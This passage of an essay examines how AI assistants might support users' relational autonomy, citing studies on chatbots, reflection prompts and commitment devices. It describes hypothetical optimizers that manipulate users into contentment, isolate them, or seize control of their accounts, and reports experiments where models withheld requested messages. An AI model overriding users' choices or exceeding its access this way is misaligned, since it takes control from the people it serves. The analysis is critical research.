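A change in her attitude cannot raise the score, because each *c* depends on what would happen if she and her partner disagreed. That depends on the lease, the law, the bank and how he would react, whether or not she wants to disagree with him. If all her circumstances stay the same, so does every *c*, including the lowest. The assistant therefore has no incentive to talk her into contentment, as it did under the endorsement objective.

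It also means that an assistant limited to conversation can do very little, because it can raise her score only by saying something that leads someone to change her circumstances in her weakest area. Suppose it explains how to get her name on the lease, and this makes her 5 percentage points more likely to do it. Success would raise her score from 0.2 to 0.5, so the expected gain is 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.015. The assistant with the endorsement objective gained 0.3 by persuading her to approve of turning down her friends.

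A strong optimizer would therefore have an incentive to go beyond conversation, since it could raise her score much more if it were able to move her savings, write to the landlord or apply for jobs in her name. Each of these would make it harder for her partner to control her, but the assistant would then have a great deal of control over her. A developer who used this objective would have to count the assistant, and the company that runs it, among those who might oppose her. If the company could lock her out of her accounts, her score for control over her income should go down.

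Faced with the relocation request, the assistant would probably put off the resignation letter, because resigning first takes her score to 0.1. It would prefer her to find a job in the new city and insist on a joint lease. That is sensible advice, but the assistant would have the same reason to delay the letter even if she had thought about the risk and accepted it.

The score also gives six months of dependence the same weight as permanent dependence. People often lose control temporarily, for instance when they go back to university or have a baby. Baumann objects that Oshana and John Christman judge autonomy over time by adding up how autonomous a person is at each moment, although people develop and change their relationships over the years. A better score might measure how quickly she could regain control if the move went badly.

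### Managing friendships

Both the causal view and Oshana's give an assistant reasons to interfere in a user's relationships. Suppose the user thinks more clearly after talking to her friend Nina, while her brother interrupts her and tells her what to do. An assistant that aimed to build her skills might remind her of Nina's birthday and put her brother's messages at the bottom of her summary. Over a year, she could drift away from a brother she loves without deciding to.

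Oshana's view creates a different problem because it counts unused power. The partner's control over the flat lowers the user's score even if he has never objected to anything she wanted. In the table, she scores highest if she leaves him, but the score doesn't include how much she would miss him. An optimizer might therefore encourage her to leave by dwelling on his faults and telling her about vacant one-bedroom flats.

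Feminists developed relational autonomy partly as a criticism of the self-sufficient man, so it would be odd to build an assistant in its name that simply scores how free a user is from other people's demands. Lee (2023), in *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*, recounts Marilyn Friedman's example of Paul Gauguin, who left his wife and children to paint. Admirers saw this as an expression of his autonomy, although he had depended on his family's support. The score would also favour Gauguin, because he escaped his family's demands. Oshana could reply that a father may reasonably have to look after his children, so leaving them did not free him from an illegitimate demand. But an assistant would then have to judge whether each of a user's obligations is legitimate.

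Both problems become smaller if the assistant works openly. It could tell the user that she seems surer of herself after seeing Nina and ask whether she wants to see Nina more often. It shouldn't decide whose messages she reads. The developer could also check whether users are losing contact with people they described as important.

### The companion that counts itself

The easiest relationship for an assistant to provide is one with itself, because it is always available and never needs support in return. If the objective rewards an AI companion when a user has someone who listens to her and takes her seriously, the companion can earn that reward by keeping her talking to it.

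Trials so far give little reason to count a relationship with a chatbot among those that support autonomy. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Some typed, while others talked to a neutral or a more engaging voice, and they discussed personal topics, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. On average, participants finished the study slightly less lonely but socializing less with other people. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more.

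The design makes both findings hard to interpret. Everyone used the chatbot, so the average changes might have happened without it. People chose how much to use it beyond the required minimum, so heavy use may be a result of loneliness as well as a cause. The randomized comparisons gave more modest results. For example, personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence.

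In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. This suggests that brief daily use does no great harm. However, a study of that size could miss a small effect, and many people use companions for far longer than ten minutes.

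In a larger set of trials, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and tested the versions on more than 3,500 people, some for a month. People found moderately relationship-seeking versions the most appealing and became most attached to them, but extensive use brought no clear benefit to their psychological or social health. This is the most worrying of the results for an autonomy objective, because a system that measured support by how attached users felt would record a success.

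None of these trials measured autonomy as any relational account defines it, but they do show that people can value a companion without becoming better connected to others. A developer could address this by scoring the companion only on the support a user would still have if the company shut it down. The companion's score would then not rise if it isolated the user from other people, but it could rise if it helped her call an old colleague or find a running club.

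### Money, peers and institutions

The IMAGE programme in rural Limpopo, South Africa, suggests that introducing people to one another can also help with the control that Oshana cares about. It gave poor women small loans to run businesses. The women guaranteed one another's loans and met every two weeks at meetings where they also had training on gender roles, relationships and HIV. Pronyk, Hargreaves and colleagues (2006) evaluated the programme by randomly assigning four villages to receive it immediately and four to receive it three years later. They compared 430 borrowers with 430 women of similar age and poverty in the other villages.

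After two years, the borrowers were 55% less likely than the comparison group to have suffered violence from a partner in the past year. This estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 77%. The study covered only eight villages, and women who choose to borrow may differ from those who would not. Still, the result is encouraging, because one might have feared that a woman's new income would provoke her partner.

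The money alone may not have been enough. In a later comparison, Kim and colleagues (2009) found that women who received just loans were better off financially, but only women who also had the training showed consistent improvements in empowerment and partner violence. So the causal view and Oshana's may often recommend the same programme. An assistant could do a small part of this by helping a user open her own account and find a group of women in a similar position. It would have to be careful, because a partner who reads her messages might find out.

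Some of the user's weakness comes from other people and institutions, rather than from her or her partner. For example, landlords in the new city may rarely accept a tenant without a local job, or she may have to requalify for her profession when she moves. Rebekah Johnston, whose view Lee also describes, criticizes theories that treat oppressed people as damaged. Johnston argues instead that their social status limits their autonomy by permitting others to harass or dominate them. On this view, the remedy is to change institutions and other people's behaviour.

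An assistant that talks to one user can help her make a complaint or join a campaign, but it is unlikely to change a law. A system with millions of users might do so by drafting the same petition for all of them and telling each how many others had signed. This would be a very effective way to increase people's control over their lives, but it would also give the developer political power that nobody had voted for. A score for relational autonomy would have to include the developer's power over every user, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure that reliably.

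### Who is protected from paternalism?

The most serious objection to Oshana's view is that it could leave people like the Taliban woman with less protection. Holroyd, in *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions*, points out that we use the concept of autonomy partly to identify people whom others must not subject to hard paternalism, which attaches heavy burdens to what someone has chosen. If autonomy requires certain social relations, a woman who lacks them is not autonomous, however well she reasons. If only autonomous people have this protection, she loses it because of how others treat her. Holroyd argues that this problem arises whatever the required relations are.

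The argument has an uncomfortable implication for the relocation request. The user's partner has the money and the lease, so an assistant that followed the argument would protect his choices but not hers. It could refuse to write her letter because she depends on him, but write one for him without question.

Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues similarly against views that build equality or decent social conditions into autonomy. Her argument does not apply to Westlund's view, because a disposition to answer for oneself does not depend on how other people actually behave. Khader argues that on the views she criticizes, oppressed people have less right to decide about their own lives than the people who dominate them, and coercing them might even give them autonomy for the first time. These views also make it easy to overlook what people lose, because if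 opportunities and self-government are parts of the same good, a new opportunity can seem to compensate for the loss of a way of life that someone cared about.

Khader also doubts that such views give oppressed people good advice. Her example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, who straightens her hair, buys expensive clothes and asserts herself only indirectly. This gets her better cases and promotions, but it reinforces what her firm expects of women like her. On a view that defines good conditions by what brings success in Lydia's society, she should comply, while on one that defines them by equality, she should act as if she were already equal, at the risk of her career. Complying would probably do better on the lowest-control score, because defiance threatens her income and one lawyer is unlikely to change the firm.

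In reply, Oshana accepts that strong paternalism is sometimes justified to preserve a person's autonomy, and adds that social conditions, not concepts, diminish people. Khader answers that philosophers can choose between concepts and should consider what each would be used to justify. Natalie Stoljar, another defender, argues that autonomy requires only the freedom to depart from oppressive norms, so nobody has to be forced to depart from them. Khader replies that coercion is sometimes the best way to provide an opportunity, as when compulsory vaccination gives people the opportunity to avoid rubella.

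Humphries (2025), in *Defending Relational Autonomy*, argues that views like Oshana's in fact oppose paternalism, because a paternalist needs the kind of power over others that these views condemn. He accepts that on such views many of us are less autonomous than we think, but regards this as a problem with the world. His point about power is good and supports counting the assistant's own power in the score. This does not fully protect the user, though, because an assistant that maximizes the score would still take a little control from the user today, for example by refusing to write the letter, in return for a larger gain later.

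Another reply is to base protection from coercion on something other than social position. Catriona Mackenzie suggests rationality, and also divides autonomy into dimensions, only some of which depend on social conditions. Khader finds this ad hoc, and asks what anyone gains by calling opportunities "autonomy" when the word "opportunity" already exists. That is a fair challenge to a philosopher, but a developer can accept it. As with Narayan's thin and thick conceptions, the assistant can use competence to decide whether to respect a choice and control to decide what help to offer, and it doesn't matter much whether both are called "autonomy".

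Khader's point about hidden losses remains. An essay in The Philosopher describes development projects that ignored what women wanted and left them with more work, less economic security and more exposure to violence. The people running some projects tried to keep girls in school without noticing that there was violence at school, or that marriage offered more security than an education. They could have learned this by asking the women and girls. An assistant that aims to increase someone's control should likewise ask her which areas of her life she wants help with, and leave the others alone.

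In the relocation request, the AI system would then write the letter. Before she sent it, the system could point out once that she would have no income and no right to stay in the flat, and offer to draft a message asking the letting agent to put both names on the lease.

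## Prompting people to reflect

A single warning about lost income is a mild way to get someone to think again before she acts. An assistant could also ask her a question. Asking can be useful on most accounts of autonomy, but the account determines what the assistant should ask and what counts as a good answer.

### Three questions about one letter

Suppose the assistant has written the resignation letter and can ask the user one question before she sends it. It could test whether she endorses her motive by asking, "Do you want your partner's wishes to settle this, or do you wish they counted for less?" It could point her to a reason she may have overlooked by asking, "Has your employer said whether you could keep your job and work remotely?" Or it could let her answer a challenge, as on Westlund's account, by asking, "What would you say to a friend who thought your job should count as much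 as his?"

Suppose she replies, "He's already decided." If the question was about endorsement, her reply doesn't show whether she is glad that he decides or has given up arguing. If it was about remote work, she may not have looked into something that could change her mind, and the assistant could offer to look into it. If it was about the friend, her reply is a sign of the deep deference Westlund describes.

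*Questions* (2025) offers a taxonomy of questions, partly inspired by Socratic ones, that a "reflection machine" could ask people as they make decisions. A designer could take wording from such a list but would still have to decide what the questions are for.

### Making people think before they take advice

Most experiments on prompting have tested whether it helps people notice a system's mistakes. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied cognitive forcing, designing a task so that people have to think before they accept advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, it gave its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to make their own choice first,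 wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% under forcing and 49% for people who had no AI. Forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all the questions, however, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy, which suggests that people also turned down some good advice. People did best against bad advice when they used the designs they liked and trusted least.

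Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by Need for Cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. Both groups became much better at picking the right ingredient, so forcing also helped people who dislike thinking hard, but less reliably.

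Questions can work better than explanations. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether statements on divisive social topics were logically valid. They spotted flawed statements better when an AI system turned its analysis into questions than when it explained its analysis or gave no feedback. However, the system was always correct, so its questions always pointed toward the right answer. An assistant has no known correct answer to guide its questions when a user is deciding whether to move.

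Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested prompts on the longer outputs people now get from language models. They asked 214 people to review AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to say what the AI had assumed in a step of its plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step failed or changed, and some did both. The rest clicked "Proceed". The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Combining the questions did not help and may have done harm. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, however, so a developer who chose prompts by popularity would have picked a less effective one.

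These experiments measured accuracy or reliance, so they are relevant to the reasons account, mainly to whether people recognize reasons. They also tested people while the prompt was present. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) found that an AI system helped people tell real news from fake while they were using it, but weakened their ability to do so alone. A developer who wants to improve users' own judgement therefore has to test them without the assistant.

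### Asking people to commit themselves

A trial by Serena Soh and colleagues came closer to measuring endorsement. It measured how much young adults identified with their career plans, or felt that the plans were truly their own, which is close to what endorsement theorists have in mind. Participants reflected on their careers over four days, either by talking to GPT-4o or by answering nearly the same questions in an online form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, those who talked to the chatbot ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and identified with them slightly less. They also had slightly more doubts, but were more flexible about their careers.

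*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) classified all 17,930 messages from the trial's conversations, using language models checked against human coders. The form asked for each decision once. When the chatbot asked for a decision, about 15% of replies didn't contain one, because people combined the options or said they didn't know. The chatbot then almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges ended in a commitment, but people worded those commitments more hesitantly than others.

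Participants whom the chatbot asked to decide more often tended to have more doubts at the end. One standard deviation more requests was associated with a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt, even after adjusting for doubt at the start. This was the only clear association among the 32 that Nepal and colleagues tested on 107 people, and it was weaker and not significant in the smaller study. Undecided people also get more requests, so their indecision may explain part of the association. More doubt does not always mean less autonomy. For example, someone who realizes that she chose medicine to please her parents has good reason to feel less committed to it.

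The chatbot's questions were often leading. In 45% of its requests for a decision, it also praised what the person had said, often endorsing one of the options. Its instructions told it to ask "gently challenging" questions, but it raised a doubt of its own in only 1.2% of its messages, and more than half of the participants never received one. A developer who wants an assistant to pose Westlund's kind of challenge should count how often it does so, even with newer models, which may follow such instructions better.

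About two thirds of participants wrote that the programme hadn't changed how they thought about themselves, often because it confirmed what they already believed. They may have been right, or they may have rationalized a choice they had already made. Reflection can also go on too long. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) warns that language models may encourage rumination instead of acceptance or action, because they will keep discussing unanswerable questions indefinitely, such as whether a partner means well.

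An assistant can also do too much of the reflecting. *Reflective Agency*, which examines six AI journaling apps, concludes that too much automation can erode users' agency. Soh's chatbot largely avoided this because it almost never answered a reflective question for the participant.

### Reopening a settled decision

Someone who asks for a resignation letter may have already finished reflecting. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested what happens when an assistant reopens a decision at this point. 360 Americans played an investor who had backed a startup and worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending it to others. They later chose to withdraw their money and asked for a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were scripted.

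When the assistant simply wrote the letter, 88% of participants sent it. When it reopened the decision, 47% to 60% did, depending on how it did so. In another version, the assistant asked only whether participants wanted to hear its view or go straight ahead, and 61% sent the letter. In all these versions, participants could get the letter immediately by repeating their request.

It is hard to say whether the pauses made anyone less autonomous, because participants were acting out a scenario and had little at stake. Even among those whose assistant simply complied, 43% said at the end that they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it. But the pauses clearly had a large effect on what people did. Confidence in their decisions did not differ detectably between the groups, so a developer who measured only confidence would have missed this effect. The experiment measured action, stated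 intention and feelings of being questioned or persuaded, so it bears on agency more than on responsiveness to reasons, and tests endorsement only indirectly.

An assistant may also reopen decisions without being told to. In a separate test, Yang had six models discuss a personnel decision with a simulated executive over ten rounds. The executive then made a different decision and asked for a message carrying it out. The models wrote the message in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4 of 45 and usually asked for an explanation first, while GPT-5.5 always wrote it. Yang also tested five of the models without the earlier conversation, and they always complied. An assistant that remembers months of a user's deference, or of her enthusiasm for her job, might therefore withhold the letter because of its own impression of her.

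### The case for a reflective moment

Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, give a relational argument for prompting people to reflect. People form their preferences with the help of others, but sometimes the people around them are hostile to what they want. Kempt and colleagues imagine a young pregnant woman in a very conservative community who is inclined to have an abortion but can't discuss it with her family or most of her friends because she fears rejection. A chatbot could give her a "reflective moment" in which to distinguish her own deeply held preferences from other people's expectations. Kempt and colleagues don't think it could replace a friend, since it doesn't really understand her as a person and nobody can blame it for its mistakes.

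To separate support from interference, they represent a decision as a table of possible actions and events. The person enters how likely each event is and how much she values each outcome. A machine can support her autonomy by helping her fill in the table, but not by removing actions or adding rewards and penalties. In their example, going without health insurance is the best choice, by her own values, for someone who thinks she has a 20% chance of health problems. If better information raised her estimate to 60%, the most expensive plan would be best by the same values.

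Correcting a probability in this way helps a person respond to reasons. Asking her how much she would mind being ill is riskier, because the question might change her values instead of revealing them.

In the abortion example, the chatbot prompts the woman to reflect, but it also helps her plan her finances and find a clinic. Oshana would care most about this practical help.

*Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* makes the more basic objection that no procedure of rational reflection confers autonomy. Undemanding procedures face counterexamples, and demanding ones exclude people who intuitively govern themselves. The paper instead holds that an autonomous action comes from a person's substantive commitments. It is a product of care, which ties her passing desires to what she values. A man who drops everything to nurse his sick brother may never have asked himself whether he endorses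 doing so, and an assistant that asked him wouldn't make him more autonomous.

Reflection can also strengthen the wrong motive, because a desire may be at least as much a person's own as her considered judgement, as it is for the mother in Frankfurt's adoption example. The user's reluctance to move could be her own, while her considered view that her partner's career comes first could be something she was taught. Asking her to reflect might then strengthen the view she was taught.

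The objection seems right about the limits of reflection alone. Hill's Deferential Wife could answer many questions thoughtfully and continue to defer. Appealing to what she cares about doesn't settle whether she is autonomous either, since she may defer because she cares about her husband. A question can still be useful if it uncovers a false belief or a doubt the user hadn't mentioned. A developer should therefore not reward an assistant for how much reflection it prompts.

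### When to ask

The evidence supports a fairly restrictive rule. An assistant should do what the user asks, and add a question only if the stakes are high, the action would be hard to reverse, and there is a specific sign of conflict, such as a clash with something the user said recently or a false belief behind the request. The assistant should ask once, without praising either option, and hand over the finished work at the same time. It should accept "I don't know" or "just send it" as an answer.

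If a user has asked the assistant to question her big decisions, it can do so even when she shows no sign of conflict. If she has asked it not to, it should mention only serious facts she seems not to know.

The limits on repeated questions and praise come from the "decision-demand budget" that Nepal and colleagues propose. Yang recommends pausing only for decisions whose stakes justify it. The pauses in Yang's experiment held back the draft, so handing over the work with the question may avoid some of the drop Yang found, but nobody has tested this.

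The user could also help choose the triggers. For example, she might ask the system to question her before any decision that would cost her more than a month's pay. Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, propose that people and AI systems agree in advance on what to monitor, and that either can start a joint reflection. They warn that constant monitoring may overload people, and that people may stop paying attention if a system rarely needs them.

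The assistant would write the relocation plan without asking anything, because a plan is easy to change. Resigning is serious and hard to take back, so if the user had recently called her job the best part of her week, the assistant would put one question next to the finished resignation letter. Her habit of deferring would not be enough reason to ask, because she may be content with it. The procedural, substantive and relational accounts would each change this rule somewhat.

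| Account | Change to the rule |
|---|---|
| Endorsement | Ask only about conflicts in her own attitudes, when she is calm, and before she acts |
| Reasons-responsiveness | Ask about important facts she has missed, even if she feels no conflict |
| Strong substantive | Treat a servile motive as a reason to ask, even if she is content |
| Weak substantive | Ask in a way that treats her as competent, and stop if questions weaken her self-trust |
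| Answerability | Ask about the commitments that guide her life, and accept any answer she gives for herself |
| Control over one's life | Ask who could stop her from changing her mind, and offer help with that |

Prompts to reflect are hardest to limit under the strong substantive version, because if a user still has her servile motive after answering, the assistant has the same reason to ask again.

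### When prompting becomes pressure

People can usually tell when an assistant openly questions them. Yang's participants reported noticeably more questioning when the assistant reopened their decision. But people can miss influence that comes without a question. In one version, the assistant replaced the cancellation letter with one that only suspended the investment. Three quarters of participants sent it, and the group rated the assistant as no more pushy than one that had complied. Developers therefore need evidence besides users' ratings.

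The developer could randomly vary whether the assistant asks once or repeats its question when the user hesitates. If repeating it produces more decisions, but people stand by them less firmly a month later, the extra question is pressuring them. The developer could also compare the assistant with a static form that gives the same facts and asks the same question once. People who change their minds in both formats are probably responding to the facts.

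To detect leading questions, the developer could ask half the users what they would lose by moving and the other half what they would lose by staying. If their decisions depend heavily on which version they saw, the question is steering them. It would also be worrying if many users abandoned an action they still said they wanted to take, because the assistant would have made acting harder without changing their minds.

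If users' answers to reflection prompts keep getting shorter, they may be fatigued. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a design guide, warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and recommends testing them with a system's actual users. The developer should report the results separately for users who dislike effortful thinking, because an average could hide that a prompt helps people who enjoy such thinking but only delays everyone else.

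## Adding and removing options

Questions and warnings leave a user free to do everything she could do before. An assistant can also change her option set, the actions open to her at a given time. It might find her a remote job or, if it has access to her phone, stop an app from opening. Some people will pay to have fewer options, which suggests that adding options does not always increase autonomy.

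### Why more is not always better

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz imagined two people whose options are too poor for them to be autonomous. A man falls into a pit and has to spend the rest of his life there. He has enough food and can decide when to eat and whether to scratch his left ear, but nothing he decides makes much difference. A woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Her life depends on her decisions, but she can't think about anything except staying alive.

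Raz concluded that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options. The range must include both long-term choices that shape a life and small everyday ones, and the options must differ enough from one another. An assistant that only counted options could raise the man's score by suggesting a hundred new ways to arrange his meals. Formal measures of power that count the outcomes a person can bring about may have a similar weakness.

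It is hard to say what makes a range of options adequate. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall says Raz suggested that people need options that let them use the capacities they are innately driven to use, such as imagination and affection, and that also let them leave some of these capacities undeveloped. Wall objects that this test ignores what a particular person has already built her life around. If market pressure drives a family farmer out of business, he may have many other jobs open to him but no longer be able to lead the life he chose. Wall calls options like the farm "vital". The user's job in the relocation request might be vital in this sense, in which case ten vacancies in the new city would not replace it.

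Some new options do harm. Wall calls an option enticing if people tend to take it whenever it is available. Such an option can lead someone down a path she would have rejected if she had considered it beforehand. People also need to be able to close off some of their future options, because making binding commitments, as in a marriage between equals, is one way to run one's own life. Wall thinks this has limits, since a person who has bound herself must still have enough options left to live autonomously.

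Raz also held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, so they lose nothing of value when a bad option is removed. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that this claim is too strong, and Wall thinks that some people need access to bad options to have an adequate range of options. Developers should also be wary of the claim for a practical reason: an assistant could use it to justify deleting whatever it considered worthless. Raz himself opposed using coercion against immoral acts that harm nobody, because coercion also invades a person's autonomy.

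Gerald Dworkin's essay *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) argues that even a good option can have drawbacks. Choosing takes time and effort, people become responsible for things that used to be a matter of luck, and others may press them to choose a certain way. Suppose the user in the relocation request has a contract that ties her to her job until December, so her partner can't reasonably expect her to leave before then. If the assistant persuades her employer to release her early, she gains the option to leave, but her partner can then demand that she take it.

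A more familiar worry is that long lists make people choose badly or give up, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of offering more options was virtually zero, but results varied widely between studies. A later meta-analysis of 99 observations from 7,202 people, *Choice overload*, found that whether a large set causes overload depends on how complex the options are, how difficult the decision is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and what they are trying to do.

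So an assistant has no general reason to shorten its lists. It might have a reason with a user who has never rented before and has to compare fifty leases by tonight. Even then, it could show her five and tell her how to see the rest.

### Five ways to change someone's options

Suppose another user bets on football most evenings. One Sunday morning, after looking at her bank statement, she tells her assistant that she wants to stop. The assistant could respond in five ways.

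| Action | What the assistant does | What she can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Finds a counsellor, and a running club that meets on Friday evenings | Everything she could do before, and more |
| Rank | Lists the running club above betting when she asks for ideas for the evening | Scroll down |
| Hide | Leaves betting sites out of her search results | Type in the address, if she remembers it |
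| Delay | Makes her wait before a betting site opens | Bet after the wait |
| Block | Stops betting sites from opening on her phone | Bet elsewhere, or ask the assistant to lift the block |

Blocking restricts her most, but she will notice it the first time she tries to bet. Hiding restricts her less, but she can't object to a filter she doesn't know about, as with the hidden invitations. A developer should therefore consider both how hard an action is to get around and whether the user can tell the assistant has taken it.

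An endorsement account supports all five if she asks for them. The classic case is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged to be released. The restriction was his own even while he struggled against it. The same account gives much less support for an assistant blocking a site the user has never complained about.

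A reasons-responsive account can justify some restrictions that nobody asked for. If a betting app sends a gambler a message that her free bet expires in ten minutes, the countdown may stop her from thinking about how much she has lost that month. Removing the message would help her respond to reasons she already recognizes. The same reasoning doesn't justify removing every option she might be wrong to choose, because a person who can only do the right thing isn't responding to reasons when she does it.

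A strong substantive account might support removing servile options. In the relocation request, that could mean hiding a job that the user would take only to please her partner. It applies less to betting, which isn't servile unless she bets just because he wants her to. A weak substantive account would support restrictions that she designs herself. Someone who knows that she bets on Fridays and plans for it shows good judgement about herself, even though binding oneself can look like a lack of self-trust.

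A theorist like Oshana, who holds that autonomy requires control over the main parts of one's own life, would first add options that make it easier for the user to leave the relationship, such as a bank account in her sole name. The theorist would also ask who can lift the block. If the user's partner has the password, a block meant to support her self-control gives him control over her.

### Do people want to be tied to the mast?

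In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested a savings account with a bank in the Philippines. Clients could not withdraw their money before reaching a date or amount they had chosen, and they could not change that goal later. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its main attraction. Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28.4%) accepted. After twelve months, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more in the group assigned to receive the offer, including those who turned it down, than in the control group. The increase was only about $8 because most clients had small balances.

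The bank made exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but required documents as proof. After six months, nobody had used them. An assistant that blocks betting sites could have similar exceptions, though it could grant them without paperwork more easily than the bank could.

The account could also protect money from other people. *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a summary of work by the same economists, reports that married women with little bargaining power spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when the bank offered them an account of their own. A woman who can truthfully say she can't withdraw the money may not have to argue about it. Removing an option seems to have given some women more say over what their households bought, which fits well with Dworkin's point about pressure and Oshana's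 concern with control.

People do not always choose their commitments well. *When Commitment Fails* describes another Philippine account, in which clients promised to pay in fixed instalments and chose their own penalty for missing them. It raised savings about three times as much as an account that only restricted withdrawals, but 55% of clients defaulted and had to pay the penalty. Average savings can therefore rise even when most clients break the commitments they chose, so a developer who offers commitments should report how many users break them.

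*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) provides the closest evidence for an assistant on a phone. It analysed data from 1,933 American adults, some of whom could set daily time limits on their apps, with changes taking effect only the next day. Access to the limits reduced the use of social media, browsers and YouTube by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% of those who could set them kept limits that constrained their use until the final weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

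The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and its surveys guided participants in setting limits that matched their own ideal use. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature without this guidance would have had a smaller effect. About 42% of participants said they already used their phones the right amount, so imposing the same limit on everyone would be a mistake.

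### When she asks the assistant to lift the block

On a Sunday, the user who bets chooses a block on betting. Six weeks later, at eleven on a Friday night, she tells the assistant to lift it.

A delay can help show whether she has changed her mind or is only tempted. In the phone experiment, Allcott and colleagues randomly varied what happened when someone reached a limit. Some people could extend it at once, some had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and some could not extend it at all. Their 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, explains that even a short wait could work if temptation fades quickly, because people would then decide in a calmer state. The researchers were still studying how the versions compared.

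As an invented example, let *v* be how much the user wants to bet apart from any craving, and *c* the strength of her craving. She bets if *v* + *c* is above zero. Suppose *v* is −4, and *c* starts at 10 and halves every ten minutes. She would bet immediately, since −4 + 10 = 6. After twenty minutes, *c* has fallen to 2.5 and the total is −1.5, so she wouldn't. If she had a good reason to visit the site and *v* were 3, she would still want to after the wait. But if her craving took two hours to halve, the total would take more than two and a half hours to fall below zero. For gambling, an overnight wait therefore seems safer than a twenty-minute one.

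In the morning, she still wants the assistant to lift the block. The accounts now disagree about what it should do.

On an endorsement account, it matters whether she has come to approve of her desire to bet. If she has, she resembles Frankfurt's willing addict, and the assistant has a reason to lift the block even if she will lose a lot of money. Giving priority to what she endorsed on the Sunday would support keeping the block. *AI and Agency* (Iyer, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on research that separates people's long-term preferences from immediate desires they often regret. That distinction helps with her request on Friday night, but it helps less on Saturday morning, when she may have a new long-term preference.

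An assistant with the reasons-responsive objective would ask why. If she says that the block also stops her from opening a sports news site she needs for work, it should unblock that site straight away, and should have done so on Friday. If she says that she has lost so often that she must be due a win, her reason is bad, however calmly she endorses it, and the assistant would explain why past losses don't make a win more likely. If that didn't change her mind, it would have a reason to keep the block, but it would then be deciding which of her reasons were good enough.

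Under a strong substantive objective that forbids only servility, the assistant would lift the block for her own bets but not for bets she places just to please her partner. A stricter version might treat any return to an addiction as incompatible with autonomy, in which case the assistant would never lift the block. A weak substantive objective mainly concerns how the assistant replies. The assistant treats her as the author of the plan if it says "You asked me to hold you to this, and you have managed six weeks", but as someone it has to manage if it says "I can't let you do that".

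Her control over her own life gives the assistant reasons both for and against refusing. Refusing gives the assistant power over her, but large debts could make her dependent on her partner or a lender for years. A good compromise is a block that she can always end through a slow process that needs nobody's permission. The assistant should also make sure that the request is hers, since her partner may have told her to make it.

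It is best to settle most of this on the Sunday, when she could choose how long the block lasts, how long she must wait to end it early, and which exceptions apply immediately. If she chose an overnight wait, the assistant should lift the block the morning after she asks, even if it thinks she is making a mistake. If she knowingly chose six months with no early exit, it could hold her to that, because someone who can't use her phone to bet for six months still has nearly all her other options. It should not offer a permanent block, since it can't know what she will have reason to want in ten years.

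### How much steering people want

Most users never ask an assistant to restrict them, so developers also need to know what people want from ordinary advice. Wiesenfeld and Nov (2026), in *Autonomy or Guidance*, asked laypeople about four designs for an adviser in health and finance. Two were based on outcomes. The other two were "complete agency", which gave only information, and "guided agency", which added a recommendation. Participants consistently rejected designs that restricted their autonomy. They preferred an AI system to give only information, but a human expert to add a recommendation.

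Most people therefore seem to want an AI system to add and explain options, and are less keen for it to rank them. However, they were judging hypothetical scenarios. In a passage quoted in *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, Wiesenfeld and Nov point out that many people still use AI systems that make decisions for them, and ask whether designers should follow what people say or what they do.

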